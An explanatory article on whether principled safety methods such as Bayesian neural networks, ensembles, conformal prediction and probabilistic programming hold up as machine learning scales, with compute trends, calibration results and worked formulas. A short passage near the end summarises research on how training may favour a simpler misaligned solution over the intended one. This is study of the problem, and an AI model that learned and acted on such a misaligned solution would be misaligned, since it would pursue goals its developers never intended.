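# Do principled safety methods survive the scaling of machine learning systems?

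## What a principled safety method is, and how machine learning scaled

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody has specified what a trained system will do with a new input, so developers need some other reason to trust that it is safe, meaning that it will not misread a stop sign, leak a patient's record or pursue a goal nobody intended.

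Some researchers look for that reason in theory. A method is principled if a theorem or a normative theory (an account of how one ought to reason or choose) justifies its use, under assumptions that its users can write down. Examples include Bayesian inference; formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property; and differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A heuristic is a method that engineers use because it has performed well in tests, without a theorem showing that it must work. One heuristic is to train a chatbot on sample refusals, then count how often it refuses dangerous requests.

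"Principled" and "heuristic" describe how people justify a method, not how good it is. A heuristic may work for decades, and a theorem may rest on an assumption that is false everywhere anyone would want to apply it. Theory's advantage is that it can cover cases nobody has tested. A test on ten thousand images shows how a classifier did on those images, whereas a theorem can cover every image within some stated distance of them, including the ones an attacker would pick. Such a guarantee usually requires extra computation, and the amount tends to rise with the size of the system. Between 2010 and 2026, the arithmetic used to train a leading model grew roughly a trillionfold.

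### Bayes' rule and the three parts of a guarantee

Bayes' rule is a principled method small enough to work through by hand. It gives the amount by which a piece of evidence *E* should shift belief in a hypothesis *H*:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here *P(H)*, the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. *P(E|H)* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *P(E)* is the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. *P(H|E)*, the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

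Suppose that one coin in ten in a bag has heads on both sides and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses five heads in a row. A two-headed coin always does this, and a fair coin does it one time in 32, so

$$P(\text{two-headed}\mid 5\text{ heads})=\frac{1\times 0.1}{1\times 0.1+\frac{1}{32}\times 0.9}\approx 0.78$$

Five more heads would raise the figure to 0.99, and a single tail would reduce it to zero. The best-known defence of the rule is that a person who plans to revise beliefs in any other way will accept a series of bets that they consider fair but that together lose money whatever happens.

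A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds, given stated assumptions. Some guarantees hold with certainty and others with a stated probability. A guarantee has three parts: the statement proved, the assumptions behind the proof, and the specification, which is the precise statement of the property. Each part can fail while the other two are sound.

A gambler who relies on the figure of 0.78 can go wrong in three ways. The mathematics may be wrong. Anyone who puts the chance of five heads from a fair coin at one in 16, instead of one in 32, will arrive at 0.64. Or the mathematics may be right and an assumption false. If another coin in ten is weighted to land heads nine times out of ten, the correct posterior is about 0.54, and the gambler could not have discovered this from those five tosses. Or the mathematics and the assumptions may both hold while the specification misses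 what the gambler cares about, which is whether the game is honest, since a house can toss a fair coin and still underpay winners.

The same thing happens in safety engineering, where the stakes are higher. Someone might prove that a warehouse robot never moves faster than one metre a second within two metres of a person. The proof may contain a mistake. It may assume that the sensors detect everyone, when they could miss a worker kneeling behind a pallet. Or the robot may keep to the speed limit but drop a crate on someone's foot, because the specification didn't cover crates. Researchers can supply a certificate, such as a proof or a numerical bound, that lets others check that the guarantee holds. This protects well against mathematical mistakes, but not against sensors that miss the kneeling worker.

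Bayes' rule also becomes harder to compute as the number of hypotheses grows, because its denominator is a sum over all of them. The coin example has only two hypotheses. In a neural network, each possible setting of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is a separate hypothesis, so even a toy network with 100 parameters, each limited to ten values, has 10¹⁰⁰. Anyone who applies the rule to a real network has to approximate the posterior, and a theorem about the exact posterior may not hold for the approximation.

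### How machine learning grew

The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before deep learning, compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Even at that slow rate, the trend rose from about 3×10⁴ operations in 1952 to 2×10¹⁴ in 2010.

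Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came next. Histories often start it in 2012, when a deep network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues found no sharp break in the data, and their results barely change whether the era starts in 2010 or 2012. But growth did speed up, and from 2010 to 2022 compute for ordinary-sized systems doubled every 5.7 months. Over twelve years, that rate multiplies compute by about 40 million, compared with about a hundred at the older rate.

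The start of the next era depends on what one counts. By compute alone, Sevilla and colleagues place it in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Large corporations began to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models of the time, and the compute used for these models doubled every 9.9 months, an estimate based on only 16 systems. The researchers picked these systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards, and they warn that the apparently slower growth may be noise. An earlier OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, which Sevilla and colleagues attribute to a small sample and to treating two trends as one.

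The change in method came between about 2018 and 2020, when developers took up large-scale pretraining, in which they trained one big network to predict text from an enormous corpus and then adapted it to many uses. This approach led to the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, yet training it took only about one and a half times the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. The larger change was in the kind of system that the compute produced. Success in Go is easy to define because the game has rules and a winner, but a model that will continue any text has no single task to specify.

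*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, or about 10,000 in all. The 90 per cent interval for the annual factor is four to six. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10²⁶ operations.

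From about 2024, compute was no longer a good summary of how machine learning systems were changing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the training of a modern model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then has it attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a good score, which teaches it to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Developers had used reinforcement learning on language models before 2024, but they now devote far more resources to it. This produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents, which use software tools and act over many steps with little supervision.

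The effect shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. He credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

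It is hard to say how much of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning alone, because, as Epoch AI points out, developers also began letting models compute for longer on each question during the same few months. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a test that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch tentatively suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which would make the gains real but uneven.

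Pretraining progress has meanwhile sped up again, at least at one company. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study from the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

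That bend may have a fairly mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The data fit this well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly alike despite being released almost three years apart, so a catch-up after a flat stretch would look just like an acceleration. He also reports a worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Results from a few more models should show whether the steep part lasts.

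Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Some of those models were at the frontier of capability, and McCandlish attributes many recent gains to algorithms.

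For safety methods, "scaling" covers two changes. Models gained vastly more parameters, so proving anything about them takes more computation. They also went from sorting images into fixed categories to taking actions on computers, which makes it harder to get a method's assumptions and specification right, even where the proofs are feasible.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, is the most quoted account of why scaling succeeds. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the way to do better is to build in human knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project,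 far more computing power becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one that relied on expertise.

Sutton draws his evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go programs succeeded in the same way twenty years later, with the addition of learning by self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision replaced hand-designed features with neural networks. Sutton says that in each field, built-in knowledge helped in the short term and satisfied the researcher, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough came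 from scaling up search and learning, the two kinds of method that he thinks can make use of unlimited computation. He concludes that researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" by which a system makes its own discoveries.

Sutton's argument is about capabilities such as winning games, recognising words and labelling pictures. He does not mention safety, and other writers later extended the argument to safety research. His distinction between methods that won and methods that lost is also different from the distinction between principled methods and heuristics. The methods that lost were full of human knowledge about a particular domain, but Bayes' rule contains no such knowledge and applies to coins and proteins alike. Some of the methods that won had a good deal of theory behind them. The statistical speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, a probabilistic method for which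 exact inference is practical, and the standard search procedure in chess provably finds the best move within the depth it searches, as judged by the program's own scoring of positions. Sutton's argument does count against any method that cannot make use of more computation, or whose needs for computation grow faster than the supply. Whether a given principled method has either problem has to be worked out case by case.

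### Four outcomes

Four terms cover what can happen to a principled method as systems grow. The method is displaced if the field has stopped using it for its original purpose and uses a heuristic instead. It is absorbed if mainstream practice uses parts of it, often without the guarantee, as when engineers keep a theorem's formula but drop the conditions the theorem requires. It is confined if people still use it with its guarantee, but only for small systems or narrow tasks. It is revived if it has returned to wider use because larger AI systems made it work better or take fewer resources.

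The terms can overlap. A method is both displaced and absorbed if a heuristic takes over its original job but uses part of the method in its own training procedure. Whether a method is displaced or confined depends on whether anyone still relies on its guarantee; academic papers about it may keep appearing in either case. Whether a method counts as "revived" depends on why it came back. The term applies if language models now do the method's most laborious step and this brought it back, but not if it came back only because a regulator required it.

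## Bayesian neural networks and measuring what a model does not know

Ordinary training gives a neural network one setting of its parameters, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps the alternatives and weights each by its probability given the data. When these settings give different predictions for a new input, the training data did not determine the answer, and the system can pass the case to a person.

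Safety researchers wanted such a signal because ordinary networks are often confident and wrong. People may not question a model that is 95 per cent confident in the wrong answer, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but they have a chance to step in if it reports high uncertainty. The signal matters most on inputs unlike the training data, where a developer's test results are a poor guide to how the model will perform.

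### Averaging over networks

The designer starts with a prior, often a bell curve centred on zero for each parameter. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data *D* to give the posterior *p(w|D)*, a probability for each parameter setting *w*. To predict the answer *y* for a new input *x*, one averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

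Suppose that only three settings of a scan-reading network have appreciable posterior probability, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For Anna's scan, they give tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a weighted average of 0.71. For Ben's scan, all three give 0.71. The combined prediction is the same, but Anna's scan shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could shrink with more training data. Ben's scan is ambiguous to networks of this kind. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same sort will not remove. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the boundary between the two is a modelling convention, since a different class of model or an extra input can reclassify the same variability.

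This averaging is guaranteed to score at least as well on average as any other way of predicting, provided the correct parameters were drawn from the prior. Nobody thinks this is true of the weights of an image classifier, so the practical question is how much the false assumption matters.

A more immediate obstacle is that nobody can compute the integral. It has one dimension for every parameter, and the posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks and no usable formula. Researchers have developed four main approximations:

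- **The Laplace approximation**, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, starts from an ordinarily trained network and measures how sharply the loss (the training error) curves around it. It then fits a bell curve that is wide in the directions where the loss is flat. It describes one peak and ignores the others.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo** wanders through the parameter settings so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Radford Neal used a version called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in 1995. It is exact if it runs forever, and very slow.
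- **Variational inference** picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent bell curve for each parameter, and adjusts it to lie as close to the posterior as it can. Alex Graves made this practical for networks in 2011. The usual version doubles the number of parameters to train.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** reuses a standard training trick, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani left it on at prediction time, ran the network repeatedly and treated the variation as a sign of uncertainty.

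Dropout was popular because it required little extra work, but its Bayesian interpretation is doubtful. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) objected that a posterior has to depend on the data, whereas engineers often fix the dropout rate without looking at the data. Their paper, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, did more than any other to displace Bayesian neural networks.

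### How ensembles took over

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train the same network about five times from different random starting points, shuffling the data differently each time, and average the predicted probabilities. Each network trains on a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, as most classifiers already do. They also tried adding adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) to the training data, but this proved optional.

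On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, a single network had an error rate of 22.2 per cent, an ensemble of five had 19.1 per cent and an ensemble of ten had 18.7 per cent. Another experiment is more relevant to deferral. It took networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. Every answer to a letter is wrong, so a good method should assign it low confidence. Monte Carlo dropout assigned high confidence to its answers for some of the letters, and the ensembles assigned much lower confidence.

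*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) later made a larger comparison, testing methods on data that drifted progressively further from the training set. It corrupted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. One of its measures was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is right on 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence, that group has a gap of 0.2.

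| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | none | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The figures are calibration errors across all the corrupted versions of two photograph benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet. Temperature scaling takes little compute and rescales a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. It works well on data like the held-out set but poorly on heavily corrupted images. Dropout's median error on CIFAR-10 is slightly lower than the ensemble's, but the ensemble is far better in the bad cases, which are the ones that matter for safety.

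On MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, variational inference beat every other method under heavy shift in the data. Ovadia and colleagues reported no ImageNet result for it because they found it hard to get working on datasets of that size, so a researcher who had looked only at MNIST would have chosen the wrong method for larger datasets.

Ensembles won because they were easy, even though ten networks need ten times the training and storage of one, while the variational method needs only twice the storage. Anyone who could train one network could train five, and five gave most of the benefit. Extra capacity doesn't explain the ensembles' better calibration, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption.

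None of the methods was good enough to rely on. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data shifted further from the training data. In a test on bacterial DNA that included unfamiliar species, even the best method's predictions were correct less than 65 per cent of the time when made with at least 90 per cent confidence.

### Was the posterior any good?

A Bayesian could answer that these experiments tested poor approximations, and that the true posterior would do better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, challenged that hope. They sampled from the posteriors of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a film-review classifier, using a careful Monte Carlo method, and then tried raising the posterior to a power:

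$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto p(w\mid D)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature *T* of 1, this is the Bayesian posterior. Lower temperatures sharpen it, and *T* = 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times, with the prior sharpened to match. The image classifier improved markedly below *T* = 0.1, and at *T* = 0.0001 it was still better than at *T* = 1. The film-review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. At *T* = 1, both did worse than ordinary training. Overcounting the data should have made predictions worse if the assumptions behind the theorem held.

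Wenzel and colleagues also ran a control on artificial data generated from the prior, so that the Bayesian assumptions were true by construction. The effect vanished, and *T* = 1 was best. So either real networks and real data did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, or the sampling was at fault. The researchers then looked through earlier papers and found that many had also sharpened their posteriors, in one case through a programming mistake. They knew of no published example of Bayesian deep learning that worked well at *T* = 1, and of no publicised industrial deployment of Bayesian neural networks.

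These "cold posteriors" have several compatible explanations. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with any one of the three factors in its title. Curation means that the dataset's builders removed ambiguous examples, so each remaining label carries more information than the model assumes. Augmentation means training on flipped and cropped copies of each image, which makes it unclear how much evidence the data provide. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the effect implies underfitting, meaning that the standard posterior fits the data too loosely.

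In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Pavel Izmailov and colleagues set out to sample the posterior itself by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set at every step. They spread the work over 512 of Google's AI chips, for networks that a single chip can train in the ordinary way. Gillis and Trappenberg use the result as a reference for judging approximations that need less computation, many of which differ from it substantially. The findings partly supported the Bayesian approach. The near-exact posterior beat both ordinary training and ensembles on normal test data, and with augmentation turned off there was little sign of a cold-posterior effect. But it did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. For anyone who wanted Bayesian networks to warn of unfamiliar inputs, this is a more serious problem than the cold posteriors, because better approximations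 won't fix it.

Andrew Gordon Wilson and Izmailov gave another Bayesian reply in 2020, when they argued that ensembles are themselves a form of approximate Bayesian averaging. A neural network's posterior has many peaks, and networks from different peaks differ more in their predictions than networks from the same peak. Five separately trained networks probably reach five different peaks, while variational inference usually covers only the area around one. On this view, an ensemble may approximate the Bayesian integral more closely than the methods usually called Bayesian.

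This account of why ensembles work seems right, but it doesn't give them the Bayesian guarantee. An ensemble weights its members equally, and no theorem shows that training finds settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also note that the two methods differ in purpose, since Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually settles on it as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines models that may all be false. In the terms used here, ensembles displaced Bayesian neural networks for judging uncertainty, and practitioners absorbed the averaging without the Bayesian guarantee.

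### Language models

Surprisingly, pretrained language models are well calibrated without any Bayesian methods. When such a model gives a word a 70 per cent chance of coming next, that word comes next about 70 per cent of the time. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, so with enough data, misstating the probabilities does little to reduce it. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to correct the probabilities of 45 public models after training. None of the corrections reduced the loss by as much as 0.34 per cent, although the models could still have errors that these corrections would miss.

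Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a model that ignores the text so far and always predicts each word at its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, yet it is almost useless. Calibration on the next word can get worse when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after the later training.

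A chatbot's user also cares whether a whole answer is right, which is different from how likely each word was. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring this on trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. The two methods that did best overall sample several answers to the same question and score how far they agree. They need no retraining and no access to the model's parameters, whereas most of the Bayesian and ensemble methods in the paper's catalogue need a lot of computation, and many require training the whole model. Agreement between samples is a heuristic, though, and it fails when a model has learned a falsehood so thoroughly that it repeats it every time.

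Bayesian researchers have moved towards fine-tuning, where data are scarce. Laurence Aitchison argued for this at a November 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, which Fortuin, Khan and colleagues describe in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*. Aitchison said that if a model sees each training example only once, overfitting is not a concern and the standard objective already achieves what Bayesian averaging would. Fine-tuning may go over a few thousand examples many times, so Bayesian methods can help more. Bayesian inference also takes less computation in fine-tuning, because engineers often freeze the original network and train only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, and a posterior over the adapter has far fewer dimensions than one over the whole network.

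Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, tried something similar with models that contain many subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few for each word. After fine-tuning, they applied MacKay's Laplace approximation to one layer of each expert. With a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this gave lower calibration error than a Bayesian adapter, dropout or an ensemble on every benchmark they tried. The benchmarks were all multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, so they provide little evidence about calibration on long answers.

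In *Position*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and 23 colleagues (2024) argued that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning because the usual focus on accuracy neglects uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data. Several of them were at Dagstuhl, where one motion for debate was "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs". Supporters said the field would become irrelevant if it could not scale to them. Opponents pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data, and suggested using language models as priors. According to Fortuin and colleagues, participants conceded that other methods can sometimes measure uncertainty as well, and saw updating a model without retraining it as the benefit that only Bayes provides. That is a considerable retreat from the original safety case, though Yoshua Bengio has since proposed a safe AI predictor built on Bayesian averaging.

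### What an ensemble cannot detect

Five networks of the same design may make the same mistake because none of them is large enough to avoid it. Their agreement will then be easily mistaken for knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set out to measure how much of a language model's ignorance comes from its limited size, and how that amount changes with scale.

They start from the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Some of this loss, *E*, is irreducible because language is unpredictable. For a calibrated model, the rest is epistemic. If $\bar{L}$ is the average loss of the ensemble's members and $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction, then

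$$\underbrace{\bar{L}-E}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{(\bar{L}-L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}}-E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part is the amount by which pooling the models reduces their average loss, and it is zero when the models agree. Suppose the next word must be "yes" or "no", and two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their average loss is 0.92 whichever word appears. The researchers pool the models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, which gives 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so the visible part is 0.22 after rounding. If both models had given 0.2, the pooled probability would also be 0.2 and the visible part would be zero, even if the correct probability were 0.9.

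The researchers compared 72 groups of public models, along with small models of their own, on web text from August 2026. Both parts shrink roughly as power laws, meaning that each is proportional to the number of parameters raised to a negative power. Across six series of models, the size of this exponent ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 for the visible part and from 0.17 to 0.33 for the invisible part. The invisible part shrank faster in every series.

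For Alibaba's dense Qwen models (those that use all their parameters for every word), the exponents are 0.118 and 0.276. A model with 100 times as many parameters would therefore have

$$100^{-0.118}\approx 0.58\qquad\text{and}\qquad 100^{-0.276}\approx 0.28$$

of the original visible and invisible parts. If an ensemble of small models had captured 10 per cent of the epistemic loss, an ensemble of the large ones would capture about 19 per cent. The Qwen fit is weak evidence by itself. It rests on five pairs, each combining a Qwen2.5 model with a similar-sized Qwen3 model, so the members differ in more than their random starting points. The sizes also span a factor of less than 30, which makes the hundredfold figure an extrapolation. The other series show the same pattern with cleaner ensembles, but the visible share depends on *E*, which nobody can measure directly.

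The result has both good and bad implications for safety. As models grow, disagreement becomes a better guide to what they don't know, and among the larger public models it identified difficult passages better than the model's own spread of probabilities did. But disagreement also falls in absolute terms, and in the example above four fifths of the ignorance would still produce none. A user who gets fewer warnings from a larger model therefore can't tell how much of the decrease is because the model knows more.

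Compute is also a problem. With the same total budget, most of the ensembles in the study still predicted worse than one larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. Training one model most of the way and then letting copies diverge takes less compute, but it also reduces disagreement, by an amount that follows a third power law. Copies that branch off halfway through training lose about 63 per cent of the disagreement between independent models, and copies that branch off for the last tenth lose about 82 per cent. Adapters trained on one late checkpoint disagreed only a half to a quarter as much as full copies branched from the same point. This is a serious difficulty for Bayesian fine-tuning, because a posterior over an adapter may capture what the fine-tuning data left open but can reveal little about gaps in the pretrained model.

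### Conformal prediction

At Dagstuhl, critics of Bayesian methods mentioned conformal prediction as an alternative that needs less computation. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. It gives a set of answers instead of one and, unlike ensembles, guarantees that the right answer is included with a chosen probability. It works with any model, however bad, and requires no prior.

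The simplest version needs *n* labelled examples that the model did not train on. Each example gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest, *q* is the one in position ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the method outputs every label whose score is at most *q*.

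With 99 examples and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest score. If it happens to be 0.85, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. An easy image might get the set {cat}, and a blurry one {cat, fox, dog}. A system could act when there is one label in the set and defer when there are several. The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}}\in C(X_{\text{new}})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

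where *C(X)* is the set for input *X*. The proof is short. If the new example is just like the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9 (ties can only raise this). A bad model will still satisfy the guarantee, but its sets will be large.

"Just like the others" refers to exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the old and new examples would not change the probability of seeing them. It is weaker than the assumptions a Bayesian makes, but it often fails in deployment. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model does worse on its images, the new scores will tend to be higher than the old ones, and the right diagnosis will fall outside the set more than 10 per cent of the time. Statisticians can reweight the old examples to correct for a shift, but only if they know how the data changed. An attacker can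 do even more harm by searching for inputs on which the model fails. This can push coverage towards zero, because those inputs are not drawn at random from the same source as the old examples. An AI agent's actions also change what it encounters next, so its later inputs may not resemble the earlier ones.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. If one patient in ten belongs to a rare group, a method's prediction sets can include the right diagnosis for only half of that group and about 94 per cent of everyone else, and still reach 90 per cent overall. Conformal prediction is therefore useful for routine decisions on stable data, such as sorting similar scans. Safety researchers turned to Bayesian neural networks to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data, and conformal prediction doesn't solve that problem.

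### Bayesian theory as an explanation of training

Some researchers now use the posterior to explain which solution training finds, with no intention of computing predictions from it. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes posteriors for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to alignment by imagining two solutions to the same training task: *u*, which is simple and misaligned, and *v*, which is complex and does what the developers intended. After *n* examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of *u* is roughly

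$$n\,(\ell_v-\ell_u)+(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n$$

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The intended solution has the lower loss, so the first term counts against *u*, but the second term favours *u* for being simpler. If the losses differ by 0.001 and the complexities by 10, the posterior prefers the misaligned solution until there are about 117,000 examples. Data that specify the right behaviour perfectly could therefore still produce the wrong one, if there are too few of them. The theorem is about the posterior, however, and developers train with gradient descent, which need not find the settings that the posterior favours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say so themselves, and treat the link between the two as a hypothesis that has been a useful guide in experiments on small models.

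## Probabilistic programming

Probabilistic programming applies Bayes' rule to short programs with named variables, whereas the individual parameters of a Bayesian neural network mean nothing to a reader. The programmer writes code that describes how the data could have arisen, with a random choice wherever something is unknown, and adds statements that condition on the observations. An inference engine that works for any program in the language then returns the posterior for the unknowns.

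The coin from the bag takes five lines:

```
two_headed = sample(flip(0.1))
p_heads = 1.0 if two_headed else 0.5
for toss in ["H", "H", "H", "H", "H"]:
    observe(toss, coin(p_heads))
return two_headed
```

The `sample` statement makes a random choice. The `observe` statement adds the logarithm of the probability of an observed result to a running score. A simple engine runs the program many times and weights each run by the probability it gave to the five heads. In 1,000 runs, about 100 draw the two-headed coin and get a weight of 1 each. The other 900 get 1/32 each, or about 28 in total, so the estimated probability that the coin is two-headed is 100/128, or 0.78. To allow for another kind of coin in the bag, a programmer edits the first two lines without changing the engine.

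This engine soon becomes too slow. If a program makes 20 evenly balanced yes-or-no choices and only one combination explains the data, the engine needs about a million runs on average to find it. With 40 choices, it needs about a trillion. Better engines start from one explanation and make small changes to it, as Markov chain Monte Carlo does for neural networks, but they can get stuck when the good explanations are far apart. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast for every program, and there are strong theoretical reasons to doubt that one exists.

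The main languages handle this problem differently. BUGS, which statisticians in Cambridge began in 1989, described models with a fixed list of variables and updated them one at a time. Church, an MIT language from 2008, accepted any program with random choices, even one in which the number of variables changes from run to run, and was slow as a result. Stan (2012) requires unknowns to vary continuously so that the engine can follow the slope of the posterior, and the coin program would therefore need rewriting. Pyro, which Uber released in 2017, allows neural networks inside programs and mostly uses variational inference. Gen (MIT, 2019) lets programmers write a separate inference strategy for each model.

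### Learning a character from one example

The best-known comparison of probabilistic programs and neural networks uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) showed people and machines one image of an unfamiliar character and had them pick out another drawing of it from 20 characters in the same alphabet, a task on which random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

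Their model, Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as a small program for drawing it. If ψ is the character, θ a particular drawing of it and *I* the image, then

$$P(\psi,\theta,I)=P(\psi)\,P(\theta\mid\psi)\,P(I\mid\theta)$$

The first factor covers the number of strokes, the pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. The second adds the wobble of a human hand, and the third turns the strokes into an image. The model learned these probabilities from 30 alphabets, and the researchers tested it on other alphabets. To compare two images, it finds programs that could have drawn one of them and measures how well those programs can redraw the other.

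There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so fast image-processing routines propose candidates and the model refines the most promising. Bayes' rule justifies how the model scores candidates, but no theorem guarantees that the search will find the right ones.

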